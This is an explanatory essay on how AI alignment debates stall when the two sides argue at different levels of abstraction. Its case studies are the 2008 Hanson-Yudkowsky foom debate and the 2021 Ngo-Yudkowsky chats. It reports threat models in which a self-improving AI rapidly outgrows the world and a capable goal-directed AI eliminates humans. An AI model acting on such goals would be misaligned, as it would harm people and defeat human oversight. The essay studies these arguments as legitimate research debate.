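# Mismatched levels of abstraction in debates about AI alignment

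## What does it mean to argue at different levels of abstraction?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend for them. Researchers have argued in public since at least 2008 about how hard the problem is and what happens if nobody solves it. Some expect an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Much of the argument is about the speed and smoothness of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Several of the best-documented exchanges ended without agreement, even though the participants were well informed and wrote at great length.

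An argument may stall because the two sides are arguing at different levels of abstraction. One side defends a claim about a broad category, such as all goal-directed minds or all new technologies, while the other defends a claim about a particular case, such as one training method or the next ten years. Each side thinks the other is denying its claim, when both claims could be true. This is only one possible explanation. The parties may instead have different evidence, different values, or reasons not to concede.

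The debate is prone to this mismatch because so much of it has concerned systems that did not yet exist. Waiting for them to be built also has a drawback. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. In a passage that the law firm Wiggin quotes, the report treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

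Nobody can inspect future AI systems yet, so people reason about them indirectly. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two ways of doing this. The Engineering approach starts from the behaviour of existing systems, and the Philosophy approach starts from thought experiments about very advanced ones. In his experience, committed adherents of Engineering find Philosophy "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while committed adherents of Philosophy think most Engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. Steinhardt began closer to Engineering, but came to think that machine-learning researchers underrate Philosophy, that adherents of Philosophy underrate data, and that nobody has a single good approach.

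He gives part of his reason in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, where he argues that increasing scale can cause qualitative changes. For example, researchers had discussed learning machines since the 1950s, but learning became a dominant approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. If such shifts continue, measurements of today's systems may not reliably predict how future systems will behave. This doesn't make thought experiments more trustworthy, since the shifts can surprise philosophers as well as engineers.

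### What an abstraction keeps

To abstract is to drop details while keeping what matters for some prediction. *What is Abstraction?* (2019), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives several examples. A gas contains a huge number of particles, but someone who knows only its temperature, volume and particle count can predict its pressure with high precision. A street map of New York omits potholes, street widths and building fronts, but a walker can still use it to work out the distance between two corners. Someone who hears that a friend is going to play tennis can safely bet that the friend will not spend the next hour playing a computer game, even without knowing anything about the racket or the opponent.

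Each of these cases has a detailed model, a coarser one, and a set of questions that the coarser one answers reliably. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) describes an abstraction as a compression, often a dramatic one, that omits the information the chosen questions do not heavily depend on. So an abstraction is good or bad only relative to some set of questions. The street map, for example, works for finding the shortest walk to Central Park but is useless for deciding where to send a road-repair crew.

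Arguments can go wrong when they treat a reliable answer to a general question as an answer to a particular one. Saying what usually happens to new restaurants requires very little detail, but predicting what will happen to the one opening on the corner may require much more.

### Class claims, instance claims and linking premises

A class claim is about a whole category, such as "minds that plan well tend to seek resources". An instance claim is about one particular system, method, event or period, such as "this chatbot will not try to acquire resources". Inferring one kind of claim from the other requires a linking premise. Applying the class claim above to a particular chatbot requires a premise such as "this chatbot plans well in the relevant sense, and nothing in its training cancels the tendency". In the other direction, someone who infers that advanced AI will behave well because current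 products do assumes, without saying so, that "today's chatbots resemble future systems in whatever makes them safe".

People often leave out the premise that links a specific claim to a general one. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, sorts the arguments for working on AI by how much detail they contain. A very general argument is that AI powerful enough to transform society may plausibly arrive this century, and that if it does, influencing it is probably one of the best ways to improve the long-run future. A very specific one adds a scenario in which things go wrong and argues that the scenario is plausible. The essay reports that some people reject the entire case because experts disagree about which scenarios are plausible, but that disagreement counts only against arguments that need a particular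 scenario.

A commenter under the essay used an invented conversation to show how the same gap can mislead in the other direction. Alice persuades Bob that advanced AI will have a huge impact. Bob concludes that somebody should stop it from discriminating and keep it out of the military. Alice tells him to research how AI can learn from human feedback, because otherwise it may pursue goals nobody intended, and Bob does. The commenter objected that Alice had tricked Bob, since the reason he accepted does not support the work he took up. Alice never argued for the premise she needed to get from "AI will matter enormously" to "AI may pursue the wrong goals".

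The same commenter agreed that the general argument is more likely to be correct. However, it offers little guidance. People can infer from "greenhouse gases are warming the Earth" that emitting less of them might help, but they can't work out what to do from "the climate is messed up."

### All, most, or typical

Speakers often make claims about a class without a quantity word such as "all" or "most". Linguists call sentences like "tigers are striped" and "ravens are black" generics. A listener can interpret a generic in at least three ways, and the interpretation determines what counts as a counterexample.

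One exception refutes a claim about all members of a group. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen (2016) contrasts "all swans are white", which is false because some swans are not white, with "swans tend to be white", which a few black swans don't refute. A single exception barely weakens a claim about most members, and even a long list of exceptions proves little without a count of the cases that fit the claim. An exception weakens a claim about typical members only if it is itself a normal member. An albino raven doesn't weaken "ravens are black", but a thriving population of white ravens would. Claims about typical members are the easiest to abuse, because a defender can call each awkward case abnormal as it turns up.

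Everyday generics do not fit any of the three neatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Generic Generalizations* gives examples. People accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although every egg-laying duck is female. They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of about 1% of ticks, but reject "humans are right-handed", which is true of over 90% of humans. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* points out that the typical reading has trouble even with "birds lay eggs", since male birds are not abnormal. Defenders of that reading have to restrict the claim to a relevant subset of birds, such as mature females.

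People seem to infer more from a generic than they require before accepting it. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people often accepted a generic about an unfamiliar kind of animal when 50%, 30% or even 10% of the animals had the property. When they were given only the generic and asked how many of the animals had the property, their estimates were very high, often 100%. A speaker can therefore assert a generic on modest grounds, and a listener can take it as nearly a universal law, without either being careless.

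People also seem more willing to accept a generic when the property is dangerous. One explanation, reviewed in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026), is that failing to avoid something harmful is worse than avoiding something harmless. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found the effect in three preregistered experiments but judged that earlier work may have overestimated its size. Nearly all class claims about AI risk are about danger, so the effect could well apply to them, though how strongly is unknown.

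How broadly people read a claim also depends on their expertise. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people a set of 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge, and participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For the generic versions, psychologists gave ratings 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, given the same questions, rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than education in general.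 These differences are small, and the study did not fully separate how broad a sentence sounded from how far people believed it.

The distinction also limits what individual cases can show about a class. Schiller, in *Genericity and Inductive Inference*, argues that observed instances support belief in a generic claim rather than a universal one. On that view, a long run of well-behaved chatbots is evidence that "chatbots behave well", but concluding that every chatbot will behave well requires a further argument.

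### A restaurant, with numbers

A loan officer says that restaurants usually fail. The owner of a new one replies that this one probably won't, because it has an excellent location. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of new restaurants fail, and that a good location is found in 30% of the failures and 60% of the successes. Among 100 new restaurants the figures come out like this:

| | Fail | Succeed | Share that fail |
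|---|---|---|---|
| Good location | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| Poor location | 42 | 16 | 72% |
| All | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The loan officer and the owner are both right, because 60 restaurants in 100 fail, but only 18 of the 42 in good locations do, or 43%. If they agree that the location is good and know nothing else about the business, they can disagree only about how much location matters.

Odds make the remaining question precise. Before considering location, the odds of failure are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A good location is half as common among failures as among successes (30% against 60%), so learning that a restaurant has one multiplies the odds by 0.5. That gives 0.75, which is a 43% chance of failure. If 45% of the failures had had good locations, the multiplier would have been 0.75 and the chance of failure 53%, and the owner would have been wrong. The break-even point is 40%, where 24 well-placed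 restaurants fail and 24 succeed. So the linking premise depends on the share of failed restaurants that had good locations, which somebody could measure. Until somebody does, the loan officer and the owner won't strengthen their cases by listing more bankrupt restaurants or praising the corner again.

In a real case, the loan officer might add that the owner has never run a kitchen, and then the two of them would need failure rates for well-placed restaurants with inexperienced owners. They are now choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. The problem is worse in the AI debate because there is no record of past takeoffs, so the linking premise has to rest on analogy and theory.

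### A test in three parts

A level mismatch is a dispute that meets three conditions:

1. Both central claims could be true together.
2. The parties treat them as contradictory.
3. Restating both claims at one level dissolves the dispute or moves it to a different question.

The restaurant argument meets all three, provided the loan officer and the owner think they are contradicting each other. Once both talk about well-placed restaurants, they find out whether they agree about the effect of location.

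Compatibility is the easiest condition to meet. A claim about most members of a class is compatible with almost any claim about a single member, so a clever reader could find compatible claims in nearly any quarrel. But if the loan officer had said that every restaurant on that corner fails, the owner's reply would have contradicted him, and the condition would not be met. The evidence that the parties saw a contradiction has to come from what they said, for example from one of them offering a single exception to refute a general tendency.

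The restatement needs the most care. If it reveals a linking premise that neither side had been discussing, the difference in level was probably hindering the debate. But the two sides have an ordinary disagreement if both knew they were arguing about that premise all along, however abstractly one of them talks. The restatement can also be too charitable, because an outsider can often find a version of each view on which everybody is right. The best safeguard is to ask whether the parties would accept the restatement as what they meant.

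### Verbal disputes and factual ones

People who barely disagree can also end up arguing because they use a word differently. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in that sentence. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

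Chalmers proposes detecting such cases by banning the suspect word and seeing whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. People arguing over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer will still disagree about what he did, even if they can't use the word "murderer". But if the argument is over whether Pluto is a planet, it is hard to find any disagreement that remains without the word "planet".

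Banning words would not help the loan officer and the owner, because they mean the same thing by "restaurant" and by "fail". They are asserting two different sentences, whereas the people watching the squirrel affirm and deny the same one. The loan officer and the owner still have a factual question to settle, the effect of location. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, sets out to examine the view that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. Finding a level mismatch, however, usually means finding the question that the parties should have been arguing about. Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes a dispute merely verbal, and Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, finds problems with several accounts before proposing another, but the contrast with a level mismatch does not depend on the details.

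The two problems can occur together. If one person says "AI systems seek power", meaning most of them, and another takes it to mean all of them, part of their disagreement is about words and part may be about a particular system. Chalmers allows for such partly verbal disputes. The term "slow takeoff" has caused similar confusion because some writers use it for progress without sudden jumps, and others for progress spread over decades or centuries. Two people who both expect a smooth takeoff lasting five years could disagree about whether to call it slow.

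An ordinary disagreement about facts fails the test's compatibility condition. If the loan officer thinks that 60% of new restaurants fail and the owner thinks that 25% do, at least one of them is wrong, and they are already talking about the same class. Two camps that are said to be talking past each other may only disagree about facts in this way. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* makes that complaint about "accelerationists" and "doomers", and traces it to unstated assumptions. Opponents of regulation generally expect that AI will not be that big a deal, while advocates of safety measures tend to think it could soon have a massive impact. Those are rival forecasts of the same thing, and restating them at one level would not resolve the disagreement.

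## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about in 2008?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They called this "foom". The posts make up most of their 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The exchange is an odd case for the three-part test because both men knew they relied on different abstractions and spent much of their time arguing about which to use.

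Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely it was that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented.

### Hanson's case from economic growth

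Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve one another in private until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating any industry. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs wouldn't need such a community too.

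Yudkowsky distrusted surface analogies in general. Hanson replied, in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the purpose. Volume and mass matter when working out how hard a hammer is to carry around, while texture and colour matter when deciding whether to hang it on a wall. Comparing the hammer to a mask because their colours match is therefore superficial if the aim is to carry it, but sensible if the aim is to decorate a wall.

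His argument for using growth theory went roughly like this:

1. It is very easy to invent an abstraction that seems to explain a few distant or unusual events.
2. To find out whether it is any good, people have to try it on many familiar cases, where they can check the results.
3. Economists have spent decades doing this with theories of growth, but nobody has done it with Yudkowsky's concepts.
4. A foom would be a sudden rise in the growth rate of a broadly capable system, which is the kind of thing growth theory describes. So growth theory is the place to start.

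Hanson also had in mind a historical record in which, by his account, growth has been fairly steady for long periods, with a few sudden jumps to a much faster rate. The doubling times below are his, as Yudkowsky quotes them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. The last column gives the previous doubling time divided by the current one.

| Period | Start | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
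| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | about 1730 | 15 years (58 at first) | 57 times |

Another jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time from today's fifteen years to between 3 and 14 weeks. Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month. His estimate was tentative, and he thought there was a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series of jumps would not continue roughly as it had.

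Like Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted an enormous acceleration, but he doubted that it would happen inside one project. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry left far more room for competitors. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. He expected AI developers to share standards and copy one another in the same way, so that the whole industry would grow quickly together.

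### Yudkowsky's case from causes

Yudkowsky answered the hammer post a day later in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. He also objected that to use one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, as Hanson did, was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Yudkowsky thought that the decision to group those events together already depended on a view about what causes what.

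Yudkowsky's own method, which he set out in "The Weak Inside View", was to look for the causes behind a trend and ask whether they would still operate. For example, Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was the work of human engineers whose brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds a million times faster replaced them, Yudkowsky argued, progress ought to speed up. He would not say by how much, because he thought people could draw only loose conclusions about something this new, and only where the evidence strongly favored one side.

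The same reasoning applied to economic growth as a whole. Natural selection built human brains, which then built farms, sciences and factories while the brain's design hardly changed. An AI that could rewrite its own software would be improving the system that makes the improvements. Hanson's table contains no example of this recursive self-improvement.

Suppose computing power doubles every eighteen months while humans do the research. If the researchers were programs running on the newest chips, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second would take nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky proposed a similar model, dy/dt = e^y, whose solution goes to infinity at a finite date. He didn't mean it literally, but he saw no reason to expect the old steady doubling to continue after such a change.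 He expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode, because growth at a pace humans could follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

Hanson was unimpressed and compared the argument to a company's pitch to investors. The company studies many models of demand for its product and finds that in nearly all of them, demand grows either much slower or much faster than the interest rate. It then asks for a million dollars because some of the models predict fast growth. Hanson thought investors would be right to refuse, because very few million-dollar investments return billions. He added that growth theory already has plenty of loops in which one improvement helps another, such as larger populations producing more inventions. These loops usually still result in exponential growth, with rare jumps.

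### What counts as a tested abstraction?

Hanson had also tried to test Yudkowsky's ideas against history. Yudkowsky had written that everything speeds up when an innovation changes the process of improvement itself, as sex did for natural selection and science did for human thought. Hanson inferred from this that human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size. He added that writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

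Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates. He was interested in how fast new designs appear, which population figures may not show. In his example, a new kind of wolf could be 20% better at hunting but need 10% more energy, so the wolf population would fall as the better wolves took over. The point is fair for wolves, but it also made his theory harder to check. Hanson said he hoped there was some other data Yudkowsky could connect his abstractions to, if not the historical record.

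Yudkowsky asked which abstractions anyone could have tested before humans existed that would have predicted the effect of humans. Hanson admitted that some observers in that position might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction. So Hanson's rule can fail for the sort of event they were discussing, although that doesn't show that untested concepts would have done better.

They also disagreed about whether Hanson was following his own rule. His paper on economic growth with machine intelligence applied a standard model, in which productivity rises with practice, to an economy of computer-based workers. Yudkowsky pointed out that the paper never considered workers who think faster than humans, and asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped being "vetted". Hanson replied that economists' simplest models use a single quantity for labour, which combines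 the number of workers with their speed and training. Yudkowsky thought this missed the main point, because ten thousand researchers working for one year can't do what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Hanson then accepted that it could be reasonable to model researchers' speed separately, but neither of them did so.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky later called the kind of argument he disliked "reference class tennis", in which each player picks a different set of past cases, predicts that the new case will resemble them, and won't change their mind. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the class they picked. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had a 0% success rate. Hanson classed it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to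 play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking foolish.

Yudkowsky accepted that past cases can be a good basis for prediction. Students who planned to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it on average, and when asked about earlier essays they said "1 day before deadline". One day is therefore a better prediction for the next essay than the student's plan. But that prediction rests on many similar essays by students working in much the same way. He argued that four growth periods, each very different from the others, don't justify the same confidence.

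Hanson objected to the suggestion that he was trying to end the discussion. He had already written in *Parsing The Parable* that his was not the only or best way to use past cases, and that reasoning from past cases and reasoning from internal details are usually about equally valuable. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he also denied believing in one true analogy. He called the earlier transitions a "useful if weak" guide to how often such jumps happen and how widely the gains spread. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor, but he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly accelerated only three times. He concluded that one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom unless there was a particular reason to think it unusually powerful.

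This answers part of the complaint. Reference class tennis is only a problem if nobody can say which class is better, and Hanson proposed using the categories that a community of researchers has found useful on related problems. The weakness of this criterion is that it depends on which problems count as related. Economists had tested their categories on economies full of humans, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the results carry over to software that redesigns itself.

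### Did they argue at different levels?

As early as June 2008, Hanson wrote that his estimate for the next big innovation and Yudkowsky's estimate for full AI were "not yet obviously in conflict", because neither had said that full AI would come next. For example, the next jump might come from brain emulations (detailed computer copies of human brains) and follow the old pattern, and self-redesigning AI could break the pattern later.

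By November, though, Hanson and Yudkowsky were giving different odds on the same event, one below 1% and the other above 10%. These forecasts conflict, as do the loan officer's 60% failure rate and the owner's 25%. The most important claim therefore fails the test's first condition.

The third condition fails too. Even if both men talk only about one AI project that can rewrite its own software, Hanson expects its competitors to keep up, because he thinks AI systems improve mainly by accumulating knowledge, which developers can share. Yudkowsky expects the project to pull away, because he thinks intelligence depends mostly on a system's architecture, or basic design, and that a few deep insights account for most of a good architecture. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply its ability by about a million, which he thought was nowhere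 near enough.

Both men recognized this premise. Hanson ended his summary by saying that it all came down to how powerful architecture is and how quickly anyone can find insights about it. Yudkowsky reported asking how much of AI comes down to large insights and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". This was an ordinary disagreement because they disagreed about the linking premise itself.

This debate had a different problem with abstraction, which was that Hanson and Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in two different broad categories. Hanson classed it as a growth episode. Yudkowsky classed it as an optimisation process, meaning anything that searches a large space of possibilities and hits a small target, as natural selection and human engineering do. A reader commented under Yudkowsky's reply that if Hanson's category was very broad, so was Yudkowsky's. Similarly, a loan officer might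 compare a new restaurant to other restaurants, while the owner compares it to other businesses her family has started. Neither is being more specific than the other, so they need to find out whether a restaurant's prospects depend more on the trade or on the family.

Another commenter, in a later thread called *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, took the opposite view, that the crux of the disagreement is how special AI is compared with other technologies. On that view, the dispute was about whether AI is an exception to the general class of technologies. This is partly right, since Yudkowsky said that self-improving AI was unlike anything before it and that he would rather not argue by analogy at all. But he supported the exception with generalisations about evolution and brains, and Hanson challenged those too.

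### How the side predictions turned out

Both men made claims about AI that later events could test. About fifteen years after the debate, a reader went through the book and scored those claims. The reader used only this book, to avoid cherry-picking predictions, and considered only questions on which there was now strong evidence. On each question, the winner was the man whose followers would have been less surprised by the evidence.

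| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) |
| Which will come first, AI or brain emulations? | Yudkowsky (AI), by a little |
| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson (yes) |
| Will improvements to one AI system carry over to others? | Hanson (yes) |
| Do clever algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson (no) |

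The reader concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. AI progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power.

Several of these verdicts are open to challenge. Some commenters on the scoring pointed out that developers mostly train new models from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of AIs that can't trade knowledge. Others replied that developers routinely adapt existing models to new tasks, and that hobbyists were already training small models on text from GPT-4. One commenter defended Yudkowsky on algorithms by arguing that researchers in 2008 might have got a long way with the hardware they had if they'd been given today's research papers.

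The book was too vague for the reader to decide whether AI would need the knowledge that humans have accumulated, and whether progress would come from a few big insights or many small ones. On the first question, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which seems to support Yudkowsky, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

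The reader also took the results as support for Hanson's rule of trusting tested abstractions. Five questions scored by one person are weak evidence for that, especially since two are nearly the same. Hanson also got one of the five wrong using his own methods, when he guessed from trend projections that emulations would come first. The scoring couldn't cover the main dispute, because no AI project had either taken over the world or clearly lost the chance to.

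Yudkowsky has conceded one point himself, writing in September 2021 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" over the 2010s than the picture he had argued to Hanson. He took this to show that events can be more extreme than the part of his view he is sure of, not that Hanson was right. In another conversation from that period, he said that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than he was. The reader who did the scoring searched the book for the prediction behind this second remark but couldn't find a clear statement of it.

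Hanson's position has changed little. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which he expects a transition lasting about a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months or faster. In a passage that appears in *While I’ve written on this many times before*, he says that large parts of the world grew together in past transitions, and that a decade should give developers plenty of time to notice alignment problems in testing. In *Vet Abstractions*, online by July 2024, he calls the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. But he had earlier qualified that criticism, saying that established ideas about growth should shape how people think about AI until they "actually see substantial AI self-growth".

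## Why did the 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky stall?

In late 2021, Yudkowsky argued about AI risk with Richard Ngo, a researcher working on AI governance. They used chat channels that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organization Yudkowsky co-founded, had set up for them. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, moderated, and MIRI published the logs with very few edits. Yudkowsky then had a similar conversation with another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, which Shah and Yudkowsky published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

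Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would happen before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. By Soares's account, Ngo hoped for a long period in which AI was very useful but not yet dangerous, which people could use to learn how to align it and perhaps to make the world safe. Yudkowsky expected little or no such period, because he thought any AI powerful enough to make the world safe would also be powerful enough to end it. But they spent much of their time instead debating how far to trust a general theory about AI.

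### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky went back to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Ngo said that Yudkowsky had focused too much on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, and too little on how messy even powerful abstractions become in the real world. Since that debate, deep learning had made AI far more capable without any recursive self-improvement.

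Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake, but described it as making "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". He compared it to the mistake of a company that looks forward to the challenge of serving a million users, but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. The company's ideas about serving a million users may have been fine. In the same way, developers had found that they could make progress by using huge amounts of computing power, but Yudkowsky still believed that a sufficiently smart AI would foom if people lost control of it.

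Ngo replied that the argument had also needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. He said that with this premise included, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to say such things out loud. Within half an hour, they had identified a linking premise and agreed that it had been missing.

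Ngo then argued that if one surprise had made recursive self-improvement less relevant, another might do the same to consequentialism, the concept on which Yudkowsky's current argument depends. A consequentialist system, in Yudkowsky's sense, predicts the results of different actions and picks those that serve its goals. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI capable of very powerful work will do this, and that most of the goals it might have would lead it to get rid of people.

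Yudkowsky said he had already allowed for that by telling people to prepare for a "miracle". Ngo had taken the word to mean an event with negligible probability. Yudkowsky didn't mean that, although he put the chance of a miracle saving everyone at less than 10%. After clearing this up, Ngo said he was "significantly less confident about how much we actually disagree", at least about how AI would think. Some of the dispute had been about wording, but they still disagreed about whether to expect a surprise in that particular place. Yudkowsky compared expecting one to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball had come up 37.

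### Which predictions count?

Ngo next asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. In this theory, an agent weighs each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky uses the theory to explain why capable minds tend to be consequentialist. He answered that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it.

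Ngo objected that the evidence for Yudkowsky's theory consisted of things everybody already knew. People easily overrate a theory that fits the data they have, and scientists guard against this by asking for new predictions. Ngo thought that a theory as deep as Yudkowsky claimed his was should have made some. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people have already seen what both of them did. He said that someone lost in a forest tries to work out which way is north without waiting for a tested theory of forests. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, and that the theory's weaknesses were relevant because the theory was what made them seem lost.

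Soares noticed "some talking-past happening" and suggested that each man try to paraphrase the other. They moved on to another topic instead.

Ngo clarified in a later comment, which Shah and Yudkowsky reprint, that before he could ask whether AI fits an abstraction, he needed to know that the abstraction was definite enough to predict anything. For example, if the investor George Soros says that his theory of reflexivity predicts some event, a listener can't tell whether it does. Ngo wanted advance predictions to help separate "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test. He argued that nobody asked Newton to prove that calculus was powerful before he used it on the planets, and that the sensible question was whether the planets behaved as the equations required.

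Ngo's request was similar to Hanson's demand for tested abstractions, and it was possible to meet. In the public comments, John Wentworth derived a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one nutrient into another and back, which wastes energy if it does both at once. If it uses its resources efficiently, an observer should be able to assign values to all the substances in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. Wentworth had not seen any data on whether this holds. If it does, the theory would look crisper, but it would still need an argument that it applies to future AI.

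### Would any detail have favoured Yudkowsky?

The next obstacle was that Yudkowsky did not want to explain in public what he thought separates humans from chimpanzees. He and Ngo discussed a way round this in a later conversation. Some researchers were estimating how much computation AGI would need from how much the human brain seems to use. Yudkowsky said that knowing anything in particular about how AGI works would make people trust such estimates much less, just as knowing many details of how humans and computers use energy lets people see that one figure is no guide to the other. On this reasoning, Ngo could change his mind about the estimates straight away, without hearing the details.

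Ngo was confused by this, because details had moved him in the other direction. He had been fairly convinced by the argument that humans "foomed" by biological standards, so AI would too, until he looked at how humans had done so. In a statement of his views, Ngo wrote that human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two species separated recently, so there was probably no major change in how the brain works. He attributed the difference to bigger brains, small adaptations that help children learn from others, and a rich culture to learn from. AI systems train on human culture from the beginning, so they should not get the same sudden gain from it.

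The exchange then went like this:

| Speaker | Claim | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Learning any specifics would push people in a predictable direction | Every possible finding |
| Ngo | Learning about human evolution pushed him the other way | One finding |
| Yudkowsky | Nobody can add more brain to a human, but people could run more and more of an AI | Brains and AI in general |
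| Ngo | It is hard to give a neural network more computation while it is running | The networks of 2021 |
| Yudkowsky | Designs that are hard to scale tend to get replaced by better ones | AI designs over time |

Ngo kept answering Yudkowsky's general claims with specific ones, and Yudkowsky kept replying with more general claims. One exception was enough to refute Yudkowsky if he meant that every detail would push Ngo's views in the same direction, but it proved little if he meant that details usually would, or that all of them together would. When Soares asked him to back down or clarify, Yudkowsky said that he did not know how to make the abstract argument for exactly what Ngo cared about.

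Neither man pointed out another confusion. Yudkowsky's original claim was that details weaken analogies between biology and AI. Ngo's example fits that claim, since learning about human evolution had made him trust one such analogy less, but that analogy supported Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

Ngo's point about running networks is now out of date. From 2024 onwards, developers released models that reason at length before they answer, and that often do better when they reason for longer. This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's last reply, but it doesn't justify his claim about every possible finding.

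Yudkowsky also kept his arguments general on purpose. He thought that publishing his theory of how to build AGI would be "a disservice to Earth" if it was true, and that any argument based on it would be unsound if it was false. He denied that he was merely extrapolating from human evolution, and said he never sounded confident without a detailed picture of the underlying mechanisms. But he wouldn't share that picture, so Ngo couldn't check it. This may have done as much to stall the conversation as any difference in how the two men think.

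### The search for a test

Existing AI might have helped resolve the disagreement. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020, could write fluently about almost anything. Yudkowsky considered its thinking "shallow" and expected real science to need something much deeper. Ngo thought that shallow and deep thinking lie on a continuous spectrum, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them.

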